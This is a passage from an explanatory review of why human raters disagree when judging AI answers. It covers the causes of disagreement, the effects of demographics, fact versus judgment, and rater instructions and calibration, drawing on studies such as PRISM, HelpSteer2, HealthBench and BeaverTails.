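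Whether people compare answers or score them can also change which training data looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on scores, both from an AI judge, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively.

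### What inattention, averaging and noise models can explain

Inattention probably explains some of the inconsistency. One PRISM participant gave 91 to a reply that just repeated the user's message, which suggests the participant hadn't read it. The scores for greetings could also be careless clicks, because a bored rater and one with no opinion can't be told apart in the data. But Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and type of content.

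*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read pairs of answers. Raters who agreed with others were more likely to have re-read the text, which suggests that careful reading helps. But raters who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed more often. They were probably undecided rather than inattentive, so a stricter attention check wouldn't remove them.

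Averaging works well against independent errors. Suppose 90% of raters prefer one answer, but every rater mistakenly picks the answer they don't prefer 20% of the time. The majority's preferred answer then gets only 74% of the choices, and the best-fitting gap between the scores falls from 2.2 to 1.0. With enough ratings, that answer still comes out ahead. Non-attitudes also do limited damage if people without an opinion choose at random, because their choices pull the result toward a tie without favoring either answer.

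Averaging over more raters reduces random noise, but it can't correct an influence that pushes most raters the same way. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), new raters judged answers from PRISM. Those who read the answers gave average scores within half a point of the original participants' scores, so any noise had largely canceled out. Those who heard the answers as audio gave scores about 7 points higher on average.

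A developer could instead use a richer statistical model, such as a Bradley-Terry model with a separate reliability for each rater. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge such models but object that a single measure of noise wouldn't distinguish raters who lack an opinion from raters swayed by wording, and that these problems need different remedies. They also argue that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise, because the less consistent raters gave lower harm scores. This argument is weaker because it relies on the measure that counts varied scores within a theme as inconsistency.

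More basically, a model needs data it can use to distinguish noise in a rater's choices from unusual taste. The rater's other choices may help, for example if the rater nearly always chooses the shorter answer, but showing the rater the same pair again is a more direct test.

Such tests can be inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the first showing and the repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. If raters give the same answer about 70% of the time, 500 repeats would measure the overall rate to within about four percentage points. With the 15 to 20 repeats per rater that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, each rater's own rate would have a margin of error of 20 points or more. That is precise enough to catch someone answering almost at random, but not to rank ordinary raters by reliability.

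## What raters disagree about, and how their needs differ

Some disagreement between raters is noise, but much of it probably comes from the answers themselves, above all their length. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes in the disputed pairs of answers from MultiPref (39% of its pairs) and HelpSteer2 (24%). From HelpSteer2, they included only pairs whose answers at least one rater had scored two or more points apart.

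### Ten causes of disagreement

The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. To test whether they would choose the same causes, three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset, often giving a pair more than one cause. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. A similar measure that gives partial credit for overlapping sets was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

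| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example of a disputed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% | Told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), one answer described the server and the other imitated its command line. |
| Length | 38% | 44% | On whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other 53. |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Comparing two styles of hot pot, one answer used a numbered list and the other used headings. |
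| Taste | 14% | 22% | Both answers gave a recipe for refried beans in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky". |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | For someone who had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat", only one answer brought in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics. |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | On acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer said there were none and the other listed some. |
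| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Given a garbled sum, one answer said it was impossible to evaluate and the other guessed what it meant. |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one answer refused and the other was enthusiastic. |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | When a question assumed that Latinos are privileged, one answer said they can be both privileged and oppressed, and the other rejected the assumption. |
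| Errors | 14% | 24% | Asked for an algorithm in number theory, one answer offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which solves a different problem. |

The percentages add up to about 160 in each dataset because a disagreement can have more than one cause. The four causes that involve refusals probably overlap the most. For example, the two answers about disciplining a pet could also count as a case where one complies and the other refuses. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's data on harmful requests, which may be why refusals caused so much more disagreement there.

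Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters as a group tend to favor longer answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often want different amounts of detail. Errors were a factor in 14% of disputed pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. One rater may miss an error that another notices, or both may notice it and disagree about how much it matters.

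These figures don't prove that raters disagreed because of their tastes, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers. If a rater clicked carelessly on a pair with one long and one short answer, the researchers would probably still have attributed the disagreement to length. They also looked for causes only in disputed pairs, so it isn't clear whether answers differ any less in length when raters agree. With samples of about 100 pairs, chance could move a figure such as 38% by nearly ten points.

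Sometimes the two answers barely differ. For *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), three people sorted 150 pairs of answers, 25 from each of six datasets. By majority vote, the two answers were paraphrases of each other in 26 pairs, and a rater who has to pick a winner from such a pair has little basis for choosing. In 106 of the 150 pairs, the prompt allowed more than one correct answer.

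### Unclear prompts, different users and outside raters

Someone who tells an assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server presumably knows whether they want a description or an imitation, but this isn't clear from the prompt, so raters have to guess. The assistant could find out by asking.

Other prompts are clear, but the people who send them need different answers. Suppose that a patient reading about a drug trial and a statistician preparing a lecture both ask "What is a p-value?" The patient needs an answer that explains the idea in three paragraphs, with an example about coin tosses. The statistician needs only the definition: the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis is true. Raters comparing these two answers can't tell which is better by reading more carefully, because that depends on who is asking.

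It also matters who the raters are. Suppose 70% of the people who ask about p-values are beginners, but the developer has hired raters with relevant degrees, and 80% of them are experts. If each rater picks the answer they would want, 80% choose the definition, although 70% of users would prefer the explanation. Two raters would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), which is close to the usual rate, so the developer would see nothing wrong. If all the raters were experts, they would always agree on the answer that most users don't want.

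Raters can try to judge on behalf of users, as OpenAI asked its contractors to do for InstructGPT. Padmakumar and colleagues asked three people to estimate how many out of ten others would prefer each answer. They report that this gave more reliable results than asking people for their own preference, but the estimates were still guesses about what strangers would want.

Developers can avoid the guessing by having users judge answers to their own questions, as in PRISM. Users know what they need, but they may not know whether an answer is correct. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) checked 50 PRISM conversations. It found factual claims in 12 conversations, and 9 of those 12 contained at least one error. An expert on Italian comics tested a model until it made something up. In two other conversations, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes.

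### What people say they want

PRISM's participants also wrote a few sentences about how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted these by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, mentioned by 49% of participants. Fewer than a quarter mentioned each of the others, including friendliness (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and safety (21%). Participants who didn't mention politeness may still want it, because the responses averaged only 40 words and people may have left out things they took for granted.

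On some points, people wanted opposite things. About 15% mentioned whether an AI system should seem human, and of these, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. One person disliked "cold and robotic responses", while others wanted the system to be impersonal. About 11% mentioned restrictions on what a system will say, and of these, 65% were in favor and 23% were against.

Even people who asked for the same thing could mean different things by it. Some who wanted truthfulness asked for expert consensus, others wanted to hear every side, and a few wanted unpopular facts. On a controversial topic, they could prefer different answers and all believe they were choosing the more truthful one. People also attached conditions, such as that a system should never sound human unless the user asks. A rater cannot express such a condition by choosing between two answers.

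Deciding which values a response mentioned required judgment. When a second person independently coded a tenth of the responses, the average kappa was 0.49.

### A survey of values in five countries

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied the effect of values more directly. The team, mostly from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people before collecting Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 comparisons. The survey used nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of the researchers' 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "What are some productivity hacks?", and picked one of four short answers to each.

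Meta's Llama 3.3 model wrote all four answers. One was its default answer. To get the others, the researchers asked the model for answers that reflected different values, then selected two from opposite ends of a scale and a balanced one. For 70% of the prompts, they used one of two scales developed by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel:

- **Traditional to secular-rational:** Traditional values emphasize religion, family and deference to authority. Secular-rational values emphasize reason and acceptance of social change.
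- **Survival to self-expression:** Survival values emphasize economic and physical security. Self-expression values emphasize individual autonomy and tolerance.

For example, a traditional answer to someone struggling with a loss might offer comfort in faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

The researchers scored each choice 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, and averaged each person's scores on each scale. People's averages varied widely around the middle in every country, but the five countries looked much alike. Inglehart and Welzel's scales do separate countries in surveys about subjects such as religion, abortion and national pride. The researchers suggest that everyday prompts don't bring out those national differences.

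They also had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to place the answers on the scales. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any of the models.

The researchers deliberately chose answers that differed in values, so the survey doesn't measure how often ordinary answers divide people. Models rarely offer such a choice by default. When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time, on average, and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Raters who see only ordinary answers may therefore agree more than their values suggest, which is one reason to collect more varied answers.

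The 41% also leaves out every case in which someone picked Llama's default answer over the three specially prepared ones. Americans did so 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The researchers reasonably excluded these choices because the default was usually secular-rational or self-expressive, so including it gave people two answers of that kind and only one of the opposite kind. When they included the default, people's scores moved toward self-expression, but many people in every country still leaned toward survival values.

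Some of the variation between people must also be noise. Each person saw about 14 prompts that used Inglehart and Welzel's scales. If these were split evenly between the scales, an average American's score on each scale was based on about three choices, excluding the default choices. Someone who picked three times at random from the prepared answers would score one third or less 37% of the time, and two thirds or more another 37%. The models' scores varied much less by chance, because each was an average over all the prompts for a scale. Nobody judged the same prompt twice, so the survey can't separate lasting differences in values from passing choices.

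### How much age, politics and other traits explain

Age affects which answers people prefer more clearly than other demographic traits do. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two unnamed models at once and pick the better one. Participants chose their own topics, so the raters were also the users. Among the 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

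Taste may not fully explain these shifts. Older and younger people may have asked about different things, and many of the lower-ranked models were so close that a small change in votes could reorder them.

Age was also the only trait that clearly affected helpfulness ratings in a smaller study. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts related to gender. People in their fifties found the answers less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did. Gender, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on helpfulness ratings.

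Those traits did affect ratings of other qualities. Men found the answers less toxic and less stereotyped than women did. Conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants found them more so than White participants did. These differences may be larger than usual, because the prompts concerned gender and the answers came from a model without safety filtering. Even so, people within each group disagreed a great deal. On a measure similar to kappa, agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in all six groups the researchers compared.

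Demographics also modestly affected what PRISM participants said they wanted. Other things being equal, men were about 13 percentage points less likely than others to ask for friendliness, and people with graduate or professional degrees were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale tested many traits and values without making predictions first, so some of their results could be due to chance.

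Predicting an individual's ratings from demographics is much harder. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict the ratings of people who weren't in the training data. They gave the models either no information about the person, demographic details, or some of the person's other ratings. Demographics helped considerably with a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was informative, but added little for hate speech or toxicity. A person's other ratings improved predictions in all four large datasets. The researchers also tried to predict preferences between chatbot answers, using PRISM, but with only 8,000 ratings the results were too noisy for firm conclusions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that demographics also barely predict which raters will be inconsistent.

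Raters' ages can affect a model's rank but barely help predict what one person will choose. Suppose a panel has equal numbers of younger and older raters, and 60% of the younger and 50% of the older prefer one model's answers to another's. That ten-point gap could move a model several places in a close ranking. But always guessing that a rater prefers the first model would be right 55% of the time, and knowing the rater's age wouldn't improve on that. Two raters from the same age group would agree 51% of the time, compared with 50.5% for any two raters picked at random. A developer can avoid favoring the young over the old by recruiting a balanced panel, but nearly all the disagreement would remain within each age group.

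## Why judgments of quality differ from judgments of fact

Two raters can agree about everything an answer contains and still disagree about whether it is helpful. A verdict on helpfulness combines at least three judgments:

- **Content:** what the answer includes, and whether it is correct.
- **Need:** what the person asking wants to know or do.
- **Weight:** how much each merit or fault counts.

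Raters can check only the content of an answer. For the egg question, they have to guess whether the user is a beginner. Even if they knew, they might disagree about whether the tip about cold water is worth an extra sentence.

Two raters can give the same scores for completeness and brevity and still disagree about which answer is more helpful, because they weight the two qualities differently. Suppose both raters give the long answer 9 out of 10 for completeness and 5 for brevity, and give the short answer 5 for completeness and 10 for brevity. If one rater gives completeness 70% of the weight and brevity 30%, the long answer wins by 7.8 to 6.5, but if the other reverses those weights, the short answer wins by 8.5 to 6.2.

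### Different meanings of "helpful"

Raters may have different qualities in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Suppose someone writes, "I failed my driving test for the third time." An assistant could reply with the most common reasons for failing, with reassurance, or with a plan for the next lesson. Three raters could each pick a different reply, and each could make the same choice again a month later.

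When raters disagree about which answer is more helpful, they may want different things, and the assistant may then have to adapt to each user. They may instead understand "helpful" differently, in which case the developer can define it. The developer needs to know which explanation is right, and repeating the comparison wouldn't reveal that. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking raters how they interpret the criteria, or using statistical tests that survey researchers developed to find questions that mean different things to different groups.

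### Near-perfect agreement on factual checks

Experts agree almost perfectly when a question leaves no room for judgment. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, tested AI agents on professional tasks involving blueprints, charts and other images. For 50 of the tasks, three experts independently checked an agent's work against a list of pass-or-fail criteria. Any two experts agreed 99.8% of the time, and all three agreed on 99.7% of the criteria (kappa = 0.996). Singh and colleagues had expected this because the criteria specify exact values, tolerances, required fields and formatting rules.

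In GDPval, by contrast, professionals who compared whole pieces of work agreed only 71% of the time. Chance agreement was similar in the two studies, at about 58% for the factual checks and 56% for the comparisons, so it doesn't explain the gap.

But before the experts in MKA began, a professional had already made many of the difficult judgments for each task by deciding what to check (71 criteria, on average) and how much each criterion mattered, on a scale from 1 to 5. Singh and colleagues didn't measure whether another professional would have chosen the same criteria or weights. They also left out the criteria with the lowest weights, so the 99.8% may not apply to minor points.

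Yes-or-no questions don't guarantee agreement either. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two groups of physicians checked AI models' answers to Chinese medical questions against 30 criteria per case. The groups agreed on roughly 77% of 82,500 decisions. This is an estimate from their average macro-F1 of 0.77, which is close to the plain agreement rate when raters mark about half the criteria as met, as these did. Agreement was lowest for models whose answers were often plausible but left important points implicit, such as when a patient should seek emergency care. Physicians then have to decide whether a hint is enough, a judgment that experts don't need to make when checking a number against a stated tolerance.

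People can also agree about what a user needs if the situation is clear. In *PairPref*, one user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit for coffee from an urn. Two people judged whether an assistant should follow the user's usual preference in situations like this, and they agreed 99.25% of the time (kappa = 0.985). The researchers designed the situations to have a clear answer, so people would probably disagree more about real requests.

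*LoCar* (2026), a study of voice assistants in cars, found that raters largely agreed on whether an assistant used the right honorifics and handled harmful questions properly. They agreed less on whether it managed the conversation well, for example by asking for clarification, and on whether it was concise. The researchers suggest that people differ on how brief a spoken reply should be. In all these studies, agreement seems to depend on whether raters know what separates one rating from another, which is more often clear for factual questions.

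### Separate ratings in HelpSteer2

Rating each quality on its own doesn't necessarily separate fact from judgment. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had raters score every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. The table gives figures for the final dataset, after filtering.

| Attribute | Weighted kappa | Standard deviation of scores | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
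| Helpfulness | 0.791 | 1.27 | – |
| Correctness | 0.793 | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.428 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.427 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.548 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

Correctness and helpfulness have almost identical kappas, both here and in the first ratings that Wang and colleagues collected (0.472 and 0.465). Correctness would have a much higher kappa if facts were simply easier to agree on. But the two scores have a correlation of 0.94, so raters barely distinguished between them. The guidelines also told raters to lower the correctness score if an answer left out necessary details, and to decide which details are necessary, a rater has to judge what the user needs.

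The low kappas for coherence, complexity and verbosity are misleading for a different reason. Weighted kappa depends on how much scores vary between answers, as well as on how closely raters agree. Nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so even small disagreements produced a low kappa. The kappas and standard deviations imply that two raters' scores for the same answer typically differed by between 0.7 and 1 point on every attribute, and that raters were about as close on coherence as on helpfulness.

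Verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that length had little influence on raters. But length was the most common cause of disagreement in HelpSteer2's disputed pairs. The weak correlation and the disagreement could both occur if some raters rewarded long answers and others penalized them, because the effects would cancel out in the average.

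Raters may not be able to explain how they weigh different qualities, even if a developer asks them to. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts who had scored business proposals wrote down their criteria. The researchers then adapted a language model to predict each expert's scores. Adding an expert's criteria to a description of their background made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for one.

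Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. The experts' criteria may also have changed between scoring and writing them down, or the method of adapting the model may handle long descriptions badly.

The model matched experts' exact scores about a third of the time on technical validity, market size and specificity, but less than 10% of the time on innovativeness, competitive advantage and whether a need existed. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how well a reader can judge each criterion from the proposal alone. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, because estimating it usually takes outside knowledge.

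### When facts and a rule give the wrong verdict

A developer might try to avoid difficult judgments by asking raters only about facts and then applying a rule to their answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with rules much simpler than any definition of helpfulness. They wrote four, each forbidding three features:

| Setting | What the rule forbids |
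|---|---|
| Office or school clothing | A lot of bare skin; text or images on clothes; short shorts or skirts |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; an aggressive appearance |
| Comments on an online forum | Negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion; threats; obscene language |

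For each setting, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments and recruited two separate groups of people online. One group reported which of the three features were present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation whenever a person reported at least one feature. The other group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their decision. Twenty people from each group judged every item.

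The two methods should logically give the same result, but the factual answers implied more violations in all four settings. On average, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The average absolute gap per item was about 10 points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs. People who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often.

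The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. Among meals where at least 20% of people disagreed with the majority about the factual verdict, the groups differed significantly on 63%.

People who knew the rule also knew why the features mattered, and this might have changed their answers. To check, Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group the purpose (for instance, assessing clothes for an office or school) but not the rule. This group's answers still differed significantly from those of the people who judged violations.

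In a smaller test, people who judged violations gave similar verdicts whether they considered the features before or after deciding. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that people notice more when they have to consider each feature in turn. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. Calling a medium-sized dog large is a small error in a description, but it matters more if the owner could lose an apartment over it.

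The researchers then trained image and text models to predict whether people would say an item broke the rule. Models trained on the factual answers were less accurate than models trained on direct verdicts, and they wrongly predicted more violations. Training on the factual answers reduced accuracy as much as adding 20–40% noise to the labels or removing 50–95% of the training data.

The factual answers also varied a great deal, so the study doesn't show that people agree on facts and disagree on judgments. People disagreed about whether a dog was large or a skirt was short, because neither word has an exact threshold. The researchers had also picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so borderline cases were probably more common than in ordinary data. The study shows that people apply the same vague word more strictly or leniently depending on what follows from it,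 so even a simple rule applied to their factual answers didn't reproduce their verdicts. Helpfulness has no such rule, and a formula that combines separate ratings could fail to reproduce raters' overall verdicts in the same way.

### Why physicians disagree in HealthBench

If evaluative questions were the main cause of disagreement, raters should disagree more often when a criterion uses evaluative language. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) tested this on 60,896 judgments from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. Physicians, usually two per case, decided whether an AI model's answer met a written criterion.

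Physicians checking a single criterion disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. They passed 77% of the answers, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore a little under 0.4. By this measure, the physicians agreed no better than the freelancers who compared summaries for OpenAI in 2020.

Physicians disagreed more about criteria with more evaluative wording, but the effect was small. A statistical model that included this wording, along with the lengths of the criterion and the answer, explained only 1.2% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. The real effect may be somewhat larger, because the three AI models that classified the wording agreed only moderately with one another (kappa = 0.43). They also classified most criteria as evaluative, which left relatively few factual ones for comparison.

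Missing information mattered more. For 8,526 cases, other physicians had already classified the uncertainty in the user's question.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by 2.55. When a question leaves out the patient's age or other medication, one physician may imagine a healthy adult while another imagines someone at risk. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, perhaps because physicians can agree that the evidence is unclear and that a good answer would mention it.

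### How much disagreement clearer questions could remove

By a rough estimate from the HealthBench figures, physicians would have split on about 1,130 of the 8,526 cases instead of 1,640 if they had split on questions with missing context or ambiguous wording only as often as on questions with no uncertainty. That would remove roughly 31% of the disagreement, but physicians would still have split on 13% of cases.

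This assumes that the missing information caused all the extra disagreement, but questions with gaps may also be harder in other ways. It also assumes that someone could supply everything the physicians needed.

Borgohain and Mariathas report that the type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, which is compatible with the 31%. The 3.4% measures how well the type of uncertainty predicts whether physicians will disagree on a particular case. It predicts this poorly, because physicians agreed on 72% of cases even when context was missing. Fixing a common problem can still remove many disagreements without making the remaining ones predictable.

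An experiment with added context found a smaller improvement. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,580 requests from five datasets. Three AI models all judged that 1,881 of them (53%) needed more context, which the researchers supplied as follow-up questions with answers. A rater comparing answers to "Is coffee good for you?", for example, might learn that the user has high blood pressure. Three raters judged each pair of answers with this context, and three others judged it without.

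When raters saw the context, the share who matched the majority rose for all three pairs of AI models compared, from 71% to 75%, from 66% to 71% and from 71% to 74%. Each comparison used only 100 requests, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Raters who saw the context also had to check each answer against it before choosing, so the checking itself may have contributed to the increases.

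All six percentages are less impressive once chance agreement is considered. If three people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least two always match, and on average 75% match the majority. If they also choose a tie a third of the time, the figure is 63%. Agreement with and without the context was therefore within the range that guessing could produce.

Malaviya and colleagues also tested answers that the AI models had written after seeing the context. Agreement was 3 to 9 points higher than without context, and majority verdicts of a tie became more common in all three comparisons, rising from 4% to 20% in one. The researchers suggest that people have less reason to prefer one answer when both meet the user's needs. A clearer question may therefore help partly because raters no longer have to choose between answers that would serve the user equally well.

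Physicians would still disagree somewhat even if the questions were perfectly clear, but the HealthBench data can't show how much of that disagreement is noise, because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies and, for one borderline diagnosis, agreed with their own earlier reading 53% of the time. If physicians are similarly inconsistent about AI answers, much of the remaining disagreement could come from individuals changing their minds, which more context wouldn't necessarily prevent.

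## What instructions and rater training can change

A developer often can't find out more about the person asking a question, but can tell raters how to judge the answers. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) distinguishes two kinds of instruction. Under descriptive instructions, raters give their own views, while under prescriptive instructions they all apply one standard the developer has written down. For the egg question, a descriptive instruction might be "Choose the answer you would rather receive", and a prescriptive one might be "If both answers are correct, choose the shorter".

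When raters give their own views, some of their disagreement may be noise, but the rest is the difference in preferences that the developer hoped to learn about. When they apply a written standard, disagreement means that someone misapplied it or that it was unclear, and the developer can try to fix either problem. Röttger and colleagues argue that most dataset developers had not chosen between the two approaches, so the resulting data neither represented people's opinions properly nor reflected one standard consistently.

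### An experiment with hate speech

Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on hate speech, not helpfulness. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| The question "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
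| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The 73.9% looks much like the usual agreement about helpfulness, but kappa is far lower because about 80% of the labels were the same.

Only the detailed guidelines raised agreement. People who received the short definition disagreed about as often as those who gave their personal views, and on much the same posts, so they probably relied on their own opinions.

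A helpfulness guideline may not work as well, because raters would still have to guess who is asking. A developer could tell raters to assume that the user is a beginner, and they would then agree more, but the actual user might not be a beginner.

### Calibration step by step

Calibration means training raters to apply instructions in the same way. It can involve six steps, each addressing a different source of disagreement.

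The developer begins with written definitions, which can specify whether raters should choose the answer they prefer or the one the user would prefer, and whether a wrong answer can be helpful. Definitions reduce disagreement between raters who understand "helpful" differently. They do less for raters who agree on the meaning but weigh completeness and brevity differently, unless the developer also specifies how much each should count.

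Raters can learn those weights from worked examples. If the long egg answer is marked as better because its tip about cold water justifies an extra sentence, raters can see roughly how much a useful tip should count. They still have to decide which example a new pair of answers most resembles.

In a screening test, applicants judge a set of items, and the developer hires those whose judgments match its own. The test selects raters without changing how they judge. It keeps out people who are careless or have misunderstood the task, but it can also keep out people whose settled preferences differ from the developer's. If the test included the egg answers and counted the short one as correct, experienced cooks would pass more often than beginners.

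Practice items with known answers let raters learn from their mistakes before they start. The developer can also hide such items among the real ones to catch inattention. If raters must get at least 15 of 20 hidden comparisons right, someone who clicks at random has a 2% chance of passing, while someone who gets 90% of such comparisons right has a 99% chance. But only items with fairly clear answers can be used this way, so a good score is little evidence of how a rater handles contested pairs.

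Discussing disputed cases can show why raters disagreed. If one rater missed an error, a colleague can point it out. If the raters imagined different users, they can agree on which user to assume. If they want different things from an answer, they may agree only because one of them gives in. Any of these could explain the 95% agreement among OpenAI's researchers on summaries they had discussed.

Finally, the developer adds the decisions from those discussions to the instructions so that new raters can follow them too. This deals with disagreements that nobody foresaw, but the dataset will mix judgments made under the old and new standards unless raters redo the earlier ones.

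Even after all six steps, some cases will fall outside the rules. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines, and that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022), a paper on how to define the term for different tasks, similarly notes that in criminal law, experts may still differ.

### How the BeaverTails team rewrote its criteria

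In a large project, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *BeaverTails*, a dataset of answers to provocative questions with separate judgments of harm and helpfulness. A contractor recruited the raters, who had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a screening test. About 70 of roughly 200 applicants got the job.

The contractor's reviewers checked each batch of judgments and passed it on to the researchers, who inspected at least 10% of the judgments. The researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of those they inspected. They rejected every batch in the first two weeks.

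The raters and researchers disagreed about whether a false answer counts as harmful and how an assistant should discuss topics such as gun control. At first, raters made one overall judgment of whether an answer was harmful and ranked the answers in the same sitting. Ji and colleagues then split the work into two stages, with the ranking second. In the first stage, raters checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and labeled it safe only if it passed all 14.

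The researchers report that the new format raised agreement in their quality checks by about 15%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The new format probably doesn't account for the whole rise, because the contractor also trained the raters and relayed their questions to the researchers almost every day.

These figures measure how often the researchers agreed with the raters about harm, after the contractor's reviewers had checked the work. The raters agreed with each other less often. In the larger release of the dataset, they agreed on 81.7% of the safety labels (a kappa of about 0.63). They agreed on which answer was more helpful only 62.4% of the time (a kappa of about 0.25), and their agreement on which was more harmless was no better, at 60.9%.

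The raters had a written definition of helpfulness. They were to ignore safety and correctness and judge whether the answer gave the person asking what they wanted. If two answers were about equally helpful, raters were to pick the more persuasive, specific and credible one. But the more specific answer can be the less persuasive one, and the definition didn't rank these qualities. The answers in the first release may also have been hard to tell apart, because a single small model wrote them all.

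Splitting the question may still have been worthwhile. Ji and colleagues trained one assistant on separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, and another on a single ranking that combined the two. OpenAI's GPT-4 then compared each assistant's answers with those of the original model. The assistant trained on separate rankings won 85.6% of the time on helpfulness and 82.6% on harmlessness, compared with 65.1% and 68.6% for the other. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the ambiguity of the combined question, but the two assistants also had different training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't show that the instructions caused the whole gap.

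### Different instructions for the same word

Developers have given raters very different amounts of guidance. In 2022, Anthropic largely let crowdworkers use their own intuition about what was helpful, though it told them that lying wasn't. It hoped that many varied judgments would be as useful as fewer, carefully checked ones. The limited guidance may partly explain why its researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

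OpenAI gave more direction to the raters who trained InstructGPT. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first in the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

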